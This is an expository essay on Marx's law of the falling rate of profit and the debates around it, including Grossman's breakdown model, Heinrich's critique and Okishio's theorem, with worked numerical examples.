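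Marx's calculation contains a gap, known as the transformation problem. He converted the values of finished goods into prices but left the machines and materials at their values, although firms buy those at market prices too. He noticed this and decided that his analysis did not require him to pursue it. Jefferies (2021) recounts that in 1907 the economist Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz showed that if one also converts the inputs into prices, total price can't equal total value while total profit equals total surplus value. Some defenders reply that firms buy their inputs before they sell their output, so the two sets of prices need not agree. The problem matters for the falling rate of profit because Marx derived the fall from amounts of labour, while firms earn and invest money. A fall in the rate measured in labour doesn't establish a fall in the rate measured in money unless the two move together.

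### A falling rate and a growing mass

Marx insisted that the same process that lowers the rate of profit also increases its mass. In his example of the growing workforce, 4c + 2v + 2s becomes 15c + 3v + 3s. Capital triples and the rate halves, so the mass of profit grows by half. In general, the mass grows whenever capital increases by a larger factor than the rate shrinks. If the rate falls from 40% to 8%, a capital of 1,000,000 has to grow to 5,000,000 to keep earning 400,000. Ricardo had predicted that the mass would eventually shrink, but Marx pointed out in a footnote that this came from the numbers Ricardo had picked, in which capital grows by 10% while the rate falls by a seventh.

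Marx believed that the mass of profit had to grow, apart from temporary fluctuations. As goods become cheaper, the same savings buy more equipment, and workers displaced by machines are available to operate it. This growth in profit depends on capital growing fast enough. If wages fall from half of total capital to a sixth, capital must triple to employ the same number of people. Marx thought that capitalism needed the number of wage workers to keep rising, and that a technology that reduced that number "would cause a revolution", since most people would have no work.

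A firm's total profit can rise while its rate of profit falls. In an example by Engels, a firm with a capital of £8,000 sells 5,000 pieces a year at a profit of 10s. each. Later it has a capital of £15,000 and sells 30,000 pieces a year at a profit of 2s. each. Its yearly profit has risen from £2,500 to £3,000, while its rate of profit has fallen from 31¼% to 20%. Marx thought that rising productivity had cut the profit in each piece, and that the owner was mistaken if he believed he had chosen to take less on each piece in order to sell more.

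### Idle capital, speculation and crises

In chapter 15, Marx argued that a falling rate of profit sets off the competitive struggle, reversing Smith's explanation that competition causes the fall. In his account, capitalists share profits fairly peacefully while profits are good, but when there are losses, each tries to push them onto somebody else, and competition becomes "a fight among hostile brothers".

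Marx illustrated this with an extreme case in which capital has outgrown the working population so far that adding more brings no extra profit. Some capital then has to stand idle. Established firms may leave part of their new capacity unused to protect the value of what they already have, or run it at a loss to keep newcomers out, while the newcomers try to force old capital out of use. Many people may also be unemployed because of machines or the slump, but firms don't hire them to work the idle capital because they would not bring in enough profit at the going rate. Marx stressed that such an economy has produced more than it can sell at an acceptable profit, not more than people need.

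According to Marx, a low rate of profit drives the owners of new and small capitals to speculation, credit fraud and stock swindles in search of an above-average return. Mill had said much the same about investors dissatisfied with 3%.

In the crisis that follows, prices fall, firms and then their creditors can't pay their debts, and credit collapses. Factories close, and shares, goods and machinery lose much of their value. These losses help restore the rate of profit. Suppose a mill that cost £10,000 earns £500 a year, or 5%, and goes bankrupt. If a rival buys it for £4,000 and it still earns £500 a year, the rate of profit is 12.5% with the same machinery. Unemployment also forces workers to accept lower wages, and surviving firms look for cheaper methods. Profit recovers and accumulation resumes, on a larger scale and with more machinery, until the next crisis.

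This is a plausible account of how slumps restore profitability, but slumps are poor evidence for the law. Marx said that in the extreme case the rate falls because scarce workers get higher wages, not because of mechanisation. In the same chapter, he also attributed crises to low wages, which limit what most people can buy and therefore what firms can sell. Either cause could produce crises without any long-run fall in the rate of profit.

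Crises also help large firms to absorb small ones. New equipment raises the minimum capital needed to enter an industry, and a big firm may accept a lower rate of profit for a while to ruin its smaller rivals. Marx thought this endangered capitalism, because newcomers invest to earn a high rate of profit, while giants can rely on the total amount of their profit. If a few giants controlled all new investment, he wrote, "the vital flame of production" would go out. He added that the concentration of capital would soon bring capitalism down if other tendencies did not keep dispersing capital.

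### Grossman's breakdown model

Grossman (1929), in *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown*, took that last remark as evidence that Marx had a theory of economic collapse, and tried to work it out in numbers using a scheme by the Austrian socialist Otto Bauer. The scheme starts with constant capital of 200,000, wages of 100,000 and a surplus of 100,000. Constant capital grows by 10% a year, and wages and surplus by 5%. Bauer had stopped after four years and found no problem. Grossman continued to year 35, by which time the rate of profit had fallen from 33.3% to 9.3%. The amount capitalists had left to spend on themselves after investing rose until year 20 and then shrank. In year 35 the scheme required new investment of 536,828, but the whole surplus was only 525,319.

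The Dutch astronomer and Marxist Pannekoek (1934), in *The theory of the collapse of capitalism*, objected that the collapse results from the fixed growth rate in Grossman's scheme. New capital comes out of profit, so capital can't keep growing faster than the rate of profit, yet in year 35 the scheme requires total capital to grow by about 9.5% when profit is only 9.3% of it. Real firms would invest less. Grossman had also made wages bear the entire shortfall, which left 11,509 people without work. When Pannekoek divided the available surplus between machinery and wages in the proportion the technology required, the number fell to 1,326. After that, unemployment would rise slowly, without a collapse. Rednitz, in *Grossman’s “Correction” of Marx’s Law of the Tendential Fall*, summarises the economist Andrew Kliman's further objection that Grossman kept the price of each good constant even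 though productivity was rising. If prices fall, as Marx's theory requires, output always suffices for the next year's investment.

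## Forces that offset the fall, and whether Marx's conclusion follows

Marx, unlike Grossman, took account of falling prices. In chapter 14 of *Capital Vol. III Part III* he listed six forces that slow the fall in the rate of profit or reverse it for a time. Two of them come from rising productivity, which he also saw as the cause of the fall. Better methods make both machines and the goods that workers live on cheaper. Much of the argument over his law is about whether these two effects can cancel the fall.

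### The six forces

Most of the six change either s/v or c/v in the formula for the rate of profit, (s/v) / (c/v + 1).

Longer or harder work raises s/v. An employer who lengthens the day from ten hours to twelve gets two more unpaid hours from each worker on the same machines, so surplus grows while constant capital rises only by the cost of some extra materials. Harder work can have the same effect, but not if each worker has to mind more machines, because c/v then rises too.

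Employers can also push wages below what workers normally need to live on, which lowers v and adds the difference to s. Marx called this one of the most important checks on the fall, but gave it only two sentences because he wanted to leave the analysis of competition for another work.

Cheaper machines and materials lower c. Foreign trade lowers c through imported cotton and v through imported grain. Investors could also earn a higher rate of profit in the colonies, where owners used slaves and indentured labourers, and bring those profits home. Marx added that trade enlarges industry at home and so speeds up mechanisation, which lowers the rate of profit again in the long run.

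Unemployment affects both c/v and s/v. People who have lost their jobs to machines are cheap to hire, so some firms keep doing work by hand. Other firms start new industries, especially in luxuries, with many low-paid workers and little equipment. These industries have a low c/v and a high s/v, and competition spreads their large surplus over the whole economy.

The last force, the growth of share capital, changes neither ratio. Marx thought that shareholders in railways and similar companies accepted dividends below the average rate of profit, which left more of the surplus for other capitalists. In his example of five industries averaging 22%, if the owners of the most mechanised one take only the surplus of 5 that their own workers produce, the other four share 105 on a capital of 400, or about 26%. The average over all five is still 22%.

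### A case where c/v doubles and the rate of profit rises

Marx allowed that, in isolated cases, machines and materials might get cheap enough to keep the value of constant capital from growing. Machines already in use also lose value when cheaper ones appear. *Theories of Surplus Value, Part III, Chapter 23* (2019), a blog commentary on his notebooks, quotes him as saying that the decline in the rate of profit was "far smaller than it is said to be".

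Cheaper food and clothing raise the rate of exploitation. If the goods a worker consumes each day take four hours to make instead of five, and he still works ten hours, his employer gets six unpaid hours instead of five.

Suppose 100 workers add 200 of new value in a year. Their employers have 100 invested in machines and materials (constant capital, c) and 100 in wages (variable capital, v), so the surplus is 100 and the rate of profit is 50%. Firms then double the machines and materials per worker, while better methods reduce the labour needed to make machines, materials and workers' goods by a quarter. Constant capital therefore rises to 150 instead of 200. Workers can buy the same goods for 75, so wages fall to 75 and the surplus rises to 125. The ratio c/v has doubled from 1 to 2, but the rate of profit has risen from 50% to 55.6% (125/225).

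### The indeterminacy objection

This example is consistent with Marx's assumptions. The same number of workers work the same hours for the same real wage, and total capital has grown. Critics conclude that the rate of profit could rise or fall. Mechanisation raises both c/v and s/v, and Marx never showed that the rise in c/v must have the larger effect.

Bortkiewicz, who found the flaw in Marx's conversion of values into prices, also complained that Marx had neglected the link between productivity and the rate of exploitation. *A Descriptive and Analytic Look at Marx's Own Explanations* (Petith, 2002) recounts that the economist Natalie Moszkowska showed in the late 1920s that Marx's main numerical example implies rising real wages. The example keeps the rate of exploitation at 100% as machinery accumulates. If that machinery makes workers more productive, they still get half of what they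 produce, so their real wages rise in step with productivity. Joan Robinson, the Cambridge economist, and Paul Sweezy, an American Marxist, argued in books of 1942 that this contradicts Marx's usual assumption of a constant real wage. If real wages stay constant, the rate of exploitation (s/v) rises, and Sweezy concluded that the rate of profit could then rise or fall.

The German political theorist Heinrich (2013) revived the objection in *Crisis Theory, the Law of the Tendency of the Profit Rate*, published in the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*. He argued that the law fails even before considering the offsetting forces. He reads Marx as treating the rise in s/v from higher productivity as part of the law itself, and as counting a rise in s/v as an offset only when it comes from longer or harder work.

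Kliman, Freeman and colleagues (2013) replied in *The Unmaking of Marx's Capital* that Heinrich had misread chapter 14, where the paragraph on exploitation also names methods that raise productivity and calls them counteracting tendencies. They seem to be right about the text. If the effect of these methods on exploitation is set aside, the law is simple arithmetic, because the rate of profit falls when c/v rises and s/v does not. But the same machines raise both ratios, so one still has to show which effect is larger, however Marx classified them.

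### Two workers against 24

Marx's best argument is in chapter 15. Two workers who replace 24, he wrote, cannot produce the same surplus "even if they could live on air". If each of the 24 works two unpaid hours a day, together they supply 48. Two workers on a twelve-hour day supply 24 at most, even if their employer pays them nothing. (In a draft of 1862 that Petith quotes, two men replace twenty. That version doesn't quite work, because the twenty supply 40 unpaid hours and two men who never slept could supply 48.)

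The general form of this is the ceiling argument, which puts into Marx's terms the rule that owners cannot take more than the whole output:

s/(c + v) < (s + v)/c

The rate of profit, s/(c + v), is less than (s + v)/c, because the second fraction has a larger numerator and a smaller denominator. In Marx's theory, s + v depends only on how many hours people work. If c, the value of machines and materials, grows without limit per hour of work, (s + v)/c shrinks towards zero and the rate of profit must eventually fall too.

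The table repeats the earlier example for three more rounds. In each round firms double the machines and materials per worker, and everything takes a quarter less labour to make. The last column shows what the rate of profit would have been if firms had added only a third more machines and materials each time, so that the total value of these stayed at 100.

| Round | c | v | s | c/v | Ceiling, (s + v)/c | Rate of profit | Rate if c stays at 100 |
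|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 200% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 125 | 2 | 133% | 55.6% | 71% |
| 2 | 225 | 56 | 144 | 4 | 89% | 51.1% | 92% |
| 3 | 338 | 42 | 158 | 8 | 59% | 41.6% | 111% |
| 4 | 506 | 32 | 168 | 16 | 40% | 31.3% | 128% |

The rate of profit rises at first because wages are still large, so the surplus grows a lot when cheaper goods lower them. By the fourth round employers already keep 168 of the 200 their workers add, and cutting wages to zero would give them only 32 more.

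Carchedi and Roberts, two Marxist economists who also answered Heinrich in *Monthly Review*, argued that the rate of exploitation (s/v) cannot rise for ever because there are biological and social limits to the working day. Heinrich replied in *Heinrich Answers Critics*, on MR Online, that s/v can rise in a working day of any length, as long as workers' goods keep getting cheaper. This is true, but a large rise in s/v can add little to profit. If the paid part of a ten-hour day shrinks from one hour to six minutes, s/v rises from 9 to 99, but the surplus grows only from 9 hours to 9.9.

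Heinrich's better point was that Marx compared the surplus from two workers with the surplus from 24 but forgot to compare the capital needed to employ them. In Heinrich's example, the 24 work with 60 of constant capital and earn 240 in wages. Their surplus of 48 on a total capital of 300 gives a rate of profit of 16%. The two who replace them work with 96 of constant capital, but the goods workers buy have become so cheap that their wages come to only 4. Their surplus of 20 on a total capital of 100 gives a rate of 20%. The rate of profit has therefore risen even though the ratio of constant capital to wages (c/v) has gone from 0.25 to 24. It would have fallen only if constant capital had exceeded 121. The example also refutes a further claim by Carchedi and Roberts, that denying the fall requires assuming a falling composition of capital.

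Kliman and colleagues objected to this argument because total capital shrinks, here from 300 to 100, whereas Marx was writing about economies that accumulate capital. But the owners could invest the 200 they saved in two more workshops of the same kind. They would then have 300 invested, six workers and a profit of 60, which is still 20%.

But the ceiling in Heinrich's example falls from 480% to 25%, because the 24 workers added 288 of new value on 60 of constant capital, while the two workers add 24 on 96. If the value of constant capital per worker then doubled, the ceiling would drop to 12.5%, below the owners' initial profit rate of 16%. Heinrich is right that the rate can rise while a firm replaces most of its workers, but it could not keep rising if the process were repeated without limit and the value of machines per worker kept growing.

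### Do cheaper machines cancel the growth?

The ceiling argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful. Marx wrote in *Formation of a General Rate of Profit* that the composition of capital depends on both the quantity and the price of the machines and materials each worker uses. If machines per worker double and each takes half as much labour to make, their value per worker stays the same and the ceiling does not move. The ceiling falls only if the number of machines per worker grows faster than the labour needed to make each one shrinks.

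Marx offered little to show that this must happen. Freeman, who defends the law, calls the claim that constant capital grows faster in value than wages a "categorical assertion" and the foundation of the whole argument. Even if true, that claim wouldn't show that the rate of profit must fall. In the last column of the table, constant capital stays at 100 while wages shrink from 100 to 32, so c/v more than triples, yet the rate of profit rises from 50% to 128%. The ceiling falls only if constant capital grows faster than the total new value that workers add.

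Other versions of the argument avoid this premise but require a different one. Hirsch (2021), in *Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency*, showed that a limitless rise in c/v is enough to make the rate of profit fall if s/v has an upper bound, but found no good reason for such a bound. A worker using very productive machinery may produce an enormous amount, while the employer still has to pay only what keeps that worker healthy and competent.

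Heinrich also doubted that constant capital could grow without limit, because a firm buys machines to save wages and has less to save as the wage bill shrinks. A separate dispute, over a theorem by the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio, is about whether firms would ever adopt methods that lower the general rate of profit.

Marx seems to have known how hard the proof was. According to Petith, he tried and failed to set it out in the autumn of 1862, while commenting on the English radical Thomas Hodgskin. He put the manuscript aside and filled some two hundred notebook pages, mostly trying to solve the problem. When that failed, he fell back on other explanations, mostly involving scarce natural resources. Worse soils and depleted mines would keep food, materials and machines from getting cheaper. But this explanation would bring Marx close to Ricardo, whom he criticised for blaming the falling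 rate of profit on nature.

The law still has defenders. *Technical change and falling profitability* (2025), a review in *Capital & Class*, criticises theoretical attempts to refute it and returns to Marx's own account of how technical change affects profit. Such a defence can show that the rate of profit may fall, but logic alone cannot establish how fast machines will get cheaper, because that depends on technology.

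### Did Marx abandon the law?

Marx drafted the chapters on the falling rate of profit in 1864 and 1865, and lived until 1883 without publishing them. Heinrich thinks Marx probably lost confidence in them. In a manuscript of 1875, Marx worked through many numerical relations between the rate of surplus value and the rate of profit, and noted several times that the rate of profit could rise along with the composition of capital. He also wrote in his copy of *Capital Volume One* that when a capital grows and changes qualitatively, "the rate of profit on the larger capital rises at the same time". Marx discussed crises several times in the 1870s, but Heinrich found no mention of the law in Marx's letters or manuscripts from those years.

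None of this is conclusive, as Heinrich admits. Marx had said in the 1860s that the rate could rise for a time, so his 1875 calculations need not mean he had changed his mind. The handwritten note compares a larger capital with a smaller one in the same line of business. It may only mean that a big firm with better machinery earns more than its rivals, which Marx had always believed.

Kliman and colleagues cite letters as evidence that Marx did not come to doubt the law. In July 1865 he told Engels that he had resolved all the problems in the theoretical part of *Capital*, and in 1877 he described the unpublished volumes as still in rough form, without suggesting that he doubted them. The 1865 letter can't settle what he thought ten years later, and the 1877 letter is vague. Links' *Marx was wrong about the declining rate of profit* may be more telling, because it argues against the law but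 finds no evidence that Marx ever questioned it.

Engels's editing has made the matter harder to judge. Scholars could compare his edition with Marx's manuscript only after the manuscript was published in the early 1990s. Vollgraf and Jungnickel (2002) found that Engels left only a few of Marx's sentences unchanged. In *Engels' Edition of the Third Volume of Capital*, Heinrich (1996) reports that Engels also turned seven chapters into 52 and raised the number of headings from 34 to 92.

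Engels split Marx's single chapter on the falling rate into three. He assembled the third from loose notes and titled it "Exposition of the Internal Contradictions of the Law". Marx had written that a closer analysis of the overproduction of capital belonged with the study of credit, outside his current discussion. Engels replaced this with a promise that the analysis "follows later". Heinrich believes that such changes made readers think Marx had nearly finished a theory of crises based on the falling rate of profit.

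Kliman and colleagues reply that an editor who condenses and rearranges a text does not invent its theory. The law itself is less disputed, because Heinrich accepts that the first two of the three chapters, which set out the law and the forces that offset it, follow Marx closely. His evidence casts more doubt on the theory of crises than on the authorship of the law, and the strength of the ceiling argument does not depend on who wrote it.

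### Can anyone test a law with so many offsets?

Heinrich thinks no evidence could prove or refute the law, because a past fall does not guarantee a future one and a defender can always call a rise temporary. Carchedi and Roberts answered that a pattern will recur if its causes keep operating, and compared the law to gravity. Heinrich replied that Marx's law does not give exact quantities as Newton's does when it implies that tripling one mass triples the force. If workers become twice as productive and their real wages stay the same, the value of their wages halves, which determines the new rate of exploitation, but how much more their employers must spend on machinery remains an open question.

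In the last row of Marx's example, constant capital is 400, wages are 100 and surplus is 100, so the rate of profit is 20%. If productivity doubles at the same real wage, wages fall to 50 and surplus rises to 150. The rate of profit then falls only if constant capital grows from 400 to more than 700.

Kliman and colleagues think that Heinrich asks for the wrong kind of proof. They read Marx as trying to explain a fall that he took as established fact, not as claiming that the rate must fall. Gravity likewise explains why a dropped stone lands without implying that the moon must crash into the earth. This reading makes the law easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. It also makes the law depend on the rate having actually fallen, which is doubtful for Marx's own time, since Crafts estimates that the British rate of profit was higher in 1860 than in 1770.

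Kliman and colleagues want to explain a later fall, in the United States and other rich countries since the early postwar boom. They attribute it to capital growing faster than employment, an explanation that can be tested. The economist Michl likewise restates the law as a claim about "Marx-biased" technical change, which saves labour but uses more capital. Michl looks in economic statistics for the pattern such change should produce, which is rising output per worker together with a falling output-capital ratio.

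Even if the pattern were found, no one could tell from it when the rate of profit must fall. In an economy with an output-capital ratio of 0.3 and a profit share of 40%, the rate of profit is 12%. If the output-capital ratio fell by 1% a year, a rising profit share could in principle hold the rate of profit at 12% for about ninety years, until owners were taking the whole output. Anyone who predicts an earlier fall has to explain what will stop the profit share from rising that far.

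## Would firms adopt a technique that lowers everyone's profit? Okishio's theorem

Sweezy and other critics of Marx had concluded that mechanisation could push the rate of profit either up or down. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio considered which techniques firms would choose, and proved a stronger result. If firms adopt a new technique only when it lowers their unit cost at current prices, and real wages do not change, the general rate of profit cannot fall. If he is right, firms that mechanise to raise their own profit can't lower everyone's unless something else changes too.

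Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, lists the other assumptions. Each industry makes a single product, all labour is alike, and no industry depends on scarce land. Firms use up all their capital, including machines, within one period. Competition equalises the rate of profit across industries before the new technique appears and again after it has spread. Under these conditions, the general rate rises if the technique improves the production of a good that every industry needs, directly or indirectly, counting what its workers consume. If it improves only the production of a luxury, the general rate stays the same.

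### A one-good economy

The reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy with a single product. Bidard, in *Prices, Reproduction, Scarcity*, starts with an economy that makes wheat from wheat and labour. Suppose farmers need 0.5 units of corn and one hour of labour to grow one unit of corn, and pay 0.3 corn for the hour. They spend 0.8 and keep 0.2, a profit rate of 25%. Then someone finds a technique that needs 0.6 units of corn but only half an hour of labour. At the same hourly wage the labour costs 0.15, so farmers spend 0.75 and keep 0.25, a profit rate of 33%.

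| | Wage per hour | c | v | s | c/v | s/v | Rate of profit | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old technique | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| New, same real wage | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 167% | 33% | 67% |
| New, break-even wage | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 100% | 25% | 67% |
| New, same rate of exploitation | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 67% | 19% | 67% |

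In the second row, the rate of profit has risen even though c/v has more than doubled. The output-capital ratio has fallen from 0.625 to 0.533, as Marx's argument requires, but the profit share has risen from 40% to 62.5%.

The ceiling is the rate farmers would earn if they paid no wages. It equals (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the corn used to grow one unit, so it falls from 100% to 67% whatever happens to wages. Roemer (1978), in *Continuing Controversy on the Falling Rate of Profit*, showed that a falling ceiling need not bring the actual rate down if the real wage is fixed, though some of Marx's defenders have argued that it eventually must. Farmers who now spend 0.75 on each unit will refuse any technique that needs 0.75 or more of corn, even one that needs no labour. The ceiling therefore stays above 33%. As farmers adopt further techniques, the actual rate rises and the ceiling may fall,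 but the ceiling never falls below the actual rate.

The same test rules out most of the earlier example, in which firms doubled the machines and materials per worker in every round. The rate of profit in that example rose from 50% to 55.6% and then fell to 31.3% by the fourth round, while workers kept the same real wage. Suppose a single good serves as machine, material and wage, and firms use it all up within the year. Producing one unit then costs 0.667 units at the start, 0.643 after the first round and 0.662 after the second. Firms would adopt the first change but reject the second because it raises their costs, so the rate of profit would not start to fall.

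Okishio's result also seems to contradict Marx's example of a machine that cuts the cost of an article from 20s. to 19½s. The first firm to use it made a profit of 12.8%, but once the price had fallen from 22s. to 20½s., every firm made only 5.1%. The example, however, holds the cost of materials and the money wage fixed while the price falls by about 7%. If materials, machines and workers' necessities also get about 7% cheaper, the article costs about 18.2s. to make at the same real wage, and every firm earns the 12.8% that the first one did. Mill had made the same objection to Smith, that a fall in all prices together does not change profit.

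### Several industries

In an economy with many goods, the result is less obvious, because a change in one price alters costs everywhere else. Shibata, in *On the Law of Decline in the Rate of Profit*, worked out several cases at Kyoto in the 1930s, and Okishio acknowledged him as a forerunner. Shibata started with c/v at 4 and a rate of profit of 20%. In one case, new methods raised c/v to 4.03 and the rate of profit fell to 19.88%, as Marx expected. But the new methods also made the products slightly more expensive, so no capitalist trying to cut costs would have chosen them. When Shibata changed the numbers so that c/v rose by the same amount and prices fell, the rate of profit rose to 20.08%. He then kept those methods and raised the real wage by 0.4%, which lowered the rate to 19.98%. He concluded that if c/v rises while the rate of profit falls, something other than mechanisation must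 be causing the fall, most likely higher wages or shorter hours.

Bowles's short proof of the general theorem compares a new technique that lowers unit cost at current prices with a wasteful version of it, which uses just enough extra of one input to cancel the saving. A firm using the wasteful version has the same cost as before, so it can charge the same price and earn the same rate of profit. No other industry's costs change either, so the general rate stays the same. Removing the waste reduces the economy's use of one input without increasing its use of any other, and a standard theorem about such systems of equations implies that the general rate must then rise.

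In the corn economy, the wasteful version would use 0.65 corn instead of 0.6. With wages of 0.15, it costs 0.8 and earns 25%, the same as the old technique. Saving the extra 0.05 raises the rate of profit to 33%.

Okishio's theorem is about everyone's profit at the new prices that follow a cheaper technique. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997) make this point in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, in reply to the complaint that the theorem is trivial because a cheaper technique obviously raises profit. They answer that this is obvious only for the first firm to adopt the technique, while the old prices still hold. For instance, a cheaper way to make luxuries brings the first firm extra profit but leaves the general rate unchanged.

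Nakatani and Hagiwara also extended the theorem to new products. A new consumer good changes what workers buy, so their basket of goods can no longer be held fixed. Nakatani and Hagiwara assume instead that workers could still afford the old basket and switch only if they prefer the new one. Under that assumption, the rate of profit still rises. They note that the theorem can fail if firms judge a technique at prices that are temporarily out of line, because it may look cheap at those prices and turn out expensive later. The economist Neri Salvadori also found a counterexample in an economy where one process yields several products, as sheep yield wool and mutton.

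### When real wages rise

The easiest way to get a falling rate of profit is to drop the assumption of a fixed real wage. In the corn economy, net output per hour rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If workers keep their 60% share, their wage rises to 0.48 and the rate of profit falls to 19%. Basu and Orellana (2023), in *Technical change, constant rate of exploitation and falling rate of profit*, proved that cost-cutting techniques can also lower the general rate of profit in an economy with many goods, if workers win large enough wage increases to keep the rate of exploitation constant.

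In such cases the higher wage lowers the rate of profit. At a wage of 0.48, farmers who kept the old technique would earn only 2%, so they have good reason to use the new one. Okishio accepted that conflict over wages could lower the rate of profit, and he meant his theorem to separate that cause from technical change.

But the new technique does affect how far wages can rise before the rate of profit falls. If it had saved labour without using more corn, wages could have risen by 60%, as much as output per hour, with the rate still at 25%. Because it uses more corn, the rate falls once wages rise by more than a third. At a wage of 0.44, for example, the profit share is 45%, higher than the original 40%, but the rate of profit is only 22%. In Ricardo's example, by contrast, the rate falls only if the profit share does. Lyu, in *The Falling Rate of Profit under Fixed Capital and Stable Labor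 Shares*, finds a similar threshold in a model with many industries and long-lived machines, so the rate of profit can fall even when labour's share of income falls moderately.

This leaves a reduced version of Marx's law, in which mechanisation and rising wages together lower the rate of profit. Michl describes how this could happen without any firm making a mistake. Each firm takes the current wage as given and adopts a technique that raises its profit at that wage. Wages then rise because every firm has adopted the technique, and no single firm could have prevented the rise by rejecting it.

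It is unclear why wages would rise that much. Marx expected machines to throw people out of work, which makes it harder for the rest to bargain for higher pay. In *The general equilibrium effects of localised technological progress*, Yoshihara and Veneziani (2023) find no obvious relation between which innovations look profitable in advance and how income is divided as a result. If automation kept real wages flat, Okishio's condition would hold and the rate of profit would rise.

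### When prices keep falling

Kliman and Freeman, who defended Marx against Heinrich, object to the way Okishio's followers measure profit. In the corn economy the calculation values the corn that farmers plant and the corn they harvest at the same price. But if innovation keeps making goods cheaper, firms buy their inputs at one price and later sell their output at a lower one. A farmer using the new technique spends 75p per unit when corn costs £1. If the price has dropped to 92p by harvest, he makes 17p, or 22.7%, which is less than the 25% he earned before. Measured in corn, his profit is still 33%. The two rates are related as follows:

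1 + rate in money = (1 + rate in goods) × (selling price / buying price)

In *The Okishio Theorem*, Kliman (2005) gives an example with two industries, wheat and iron. In every period, output and the iron used in production grow by 10%, while hours of labour grow by only 1.2%. The real wage stays the same and the two industries' profit rates are always equal, so the example meets all of the theorem's stated conditions. Okishio's measure of the profit rate rises from 22% to 25%, while Kliman's falls from 22% to 15%. The two differ because prices end up falling by 8% a period (1.25 × 0.92 = 1.15).

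Kliman accepts the mathematics but objects that the theorem's supporters assumed prices would settle after an innovation, without stating or proving this. He acknowledges that prices would settle after a single innovation, and that his rate of profit would then approach Okishio's. But Marx was writing about continual innovation. Okishio conceded something similar late in life. In *Competition and Production Prices* (2001), he described the theorem as a comparison of two equilibria, which has no realistic meaning if competition does not bring about the second one.

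So Kliman has found a gap in the theorem as people usually state it. But his falling rate depends on the unit of measurement. He measures prices in hours of labour, or in money that always represents the same number of hours, and in those units every rise in productivity lowers prices. If the price level in pounds or dollars is stable, the rate in money equals the rate in goods, which in his example rises to 25%.

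The fall in his example also stops. Once prices are falling by a steady 8% a period, the rate of profit stays at 15%, and productivity would have to grow faster and faster to push it much lower. Freeman (1998) makes a broader claim in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem* that continued accumulation lowers the rate even when real wages are constant. He too values capital at what firms originally paid for it.

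Falling prices do hurt firms that owe fixed sums. If the farmer had borrowed his 75p at 25% interest, he would owe almost 94p at harvest and have only 92p to pay it with. This could help explain a crisis when prices are falling, but it is a weak basis for a law about long-run profit.

### When firms compete on price

Another objection, made by Shaikh (1978) in *Notes on Dobbs Theory of Crisis*, is that firms are fighting to survive and so seek the lowest unit cost in order to undercut their rivals. They may therefore buy machines that raise their profit margin but lower their rate of profit.

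Suppose a factory makes 100 shirts a year and sells them at £1 each. Its machinery cost £100 and lasts ten years, so wear costs £10 a year, and wages and materials cost another £70. Ignoring working capital, the owner makes an annual profit of £20 on the £100 invested, or 20%. New machinery would cost £200, also last ten years, and reduce wages and materials to £50 a year.

| | Old machinery | New machinery |
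|---|---|---|
| Capital | £100 | £200 |
| Wear per year | £10 | £20 |
| Wages and materials | £70 | £50 |
| Total cost of 100 shirts | £80 | £70 |
| Profit at £1 a shirt | £20 (20%) | £30 (15%) |
| Profit at 78p a shirt | −£2 (−2%) | £8 (4%) |

An owner who cares about the rate of profit keeps the old machinery. But an owner who buys the new machinery can cut the price to 78p and still make a little money, while everyone else makes a loss. The others then have to buy it too or close down, and they all end up with a lower rate of profit than before.

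It is hard to see why anyone would start this price war. An owner with £200 could instead run two factories of the old kind and make £40 a year. Roemer objects that a price has to cover a normal return on the machinery as well as running costs and wear. At a normal return of 20%, shirts from the new factory would have to sell for £1.10, so the new technique is more expensive by this measure.

Shaikh's argument is more convincing if owners fear that a rival will adopt the technique first. It is less convincing for the big firm that Marx described, which accepts a low rate of profit to ruin smaller rivals. That firm hopes to raise its prices later, which would restore its rate of profit. Michl thinks game theory, the study of how people choose when the outcome depends on what others do, might reconcile Shaikh's account with Okishio's, though theorists have barely begun to try.

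Firms can also lower their own profits by mistake. Roemer discusses a proposal by Joseph Persky and José Alberro, in which firms buy machines that would pay for themselves if they lasted as long as expected, but better machines keep making them obsolete too soon. A machine that costs £100 and brings in £30 a year after running costs returns £150 over five years. If a better machine makes it worthless after three, it has returned only £90. The expected rate of profit can then rise with every innovation while the actual rate falls. Roemer accepts that this explains a falling rate by the choices of individual firms, which he thought most Marxists had failed to do. He doubts that the fall can last, because firms that keep losing money will learn to insist that machines pay for themselves sooner.

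### When machines last for many years

Okishio's original theorem leaves out machines that last more than one period, a serious omission in a debate about mechanisation. Roemer extended it to cover them, first in the extreme case of machines that last for ever and then in a general model in which they wear out. In both, the rate of profit rises as long as firms count a normal return on their machinery as part of its cost.

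Roemer also considered firms that already own older machines. A new technique may be better than the old one, but not by enough to justify scrapping equipment that still works. In that case newcomers adopt it and earn extra profit, while established firms keep their old machines. As more newcomers arrive, the price drops and the extra profit shrinks. Established firms switch when their machines wear out, or earlier if the new technique becomes worth the loss from scrapping them. Their profits fall in the meantime, but the general rate of profit ends up higher than before.

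In *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, Lyu (2025) disputes what Roemer counts as cost. Lyu assumes that firms compare operating costs (materials, wages and wear) and leave out any return on capital. This implies two limits on how much extra machinery a firm can buy to save a given amount of labour. Below the higher limit, the machinery reduces operating cost, so firms adopt it. It also raises the general rate of profit only if it is below the lower limit. Between the two limits, firms adopt techniques that lower everyone's rate of profit.

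In the shirt factory, the new machinery saves £20 a year in wages and materials. If the factory pays these out of sales, the limits are

limit for operating cost = saving / rate of wear = £20 / 0.10 = £200

limit for the rate of profit = saving / (rate of wear + rate of profit) = £20 / (0.10 + 0.20) = £67

The new machinery costs £100 more than the old, which is between the two. It saves £20 and adds £10 of wear, so it reduces operating cost by £10 a year. But £10 a year is only 10% on the extra £100, and it drags the average down from 20% to 15%. (In Lyu's model employers pay wages in advance, so saving labour also frees some capital, and the lower limit is somewhat higher.)

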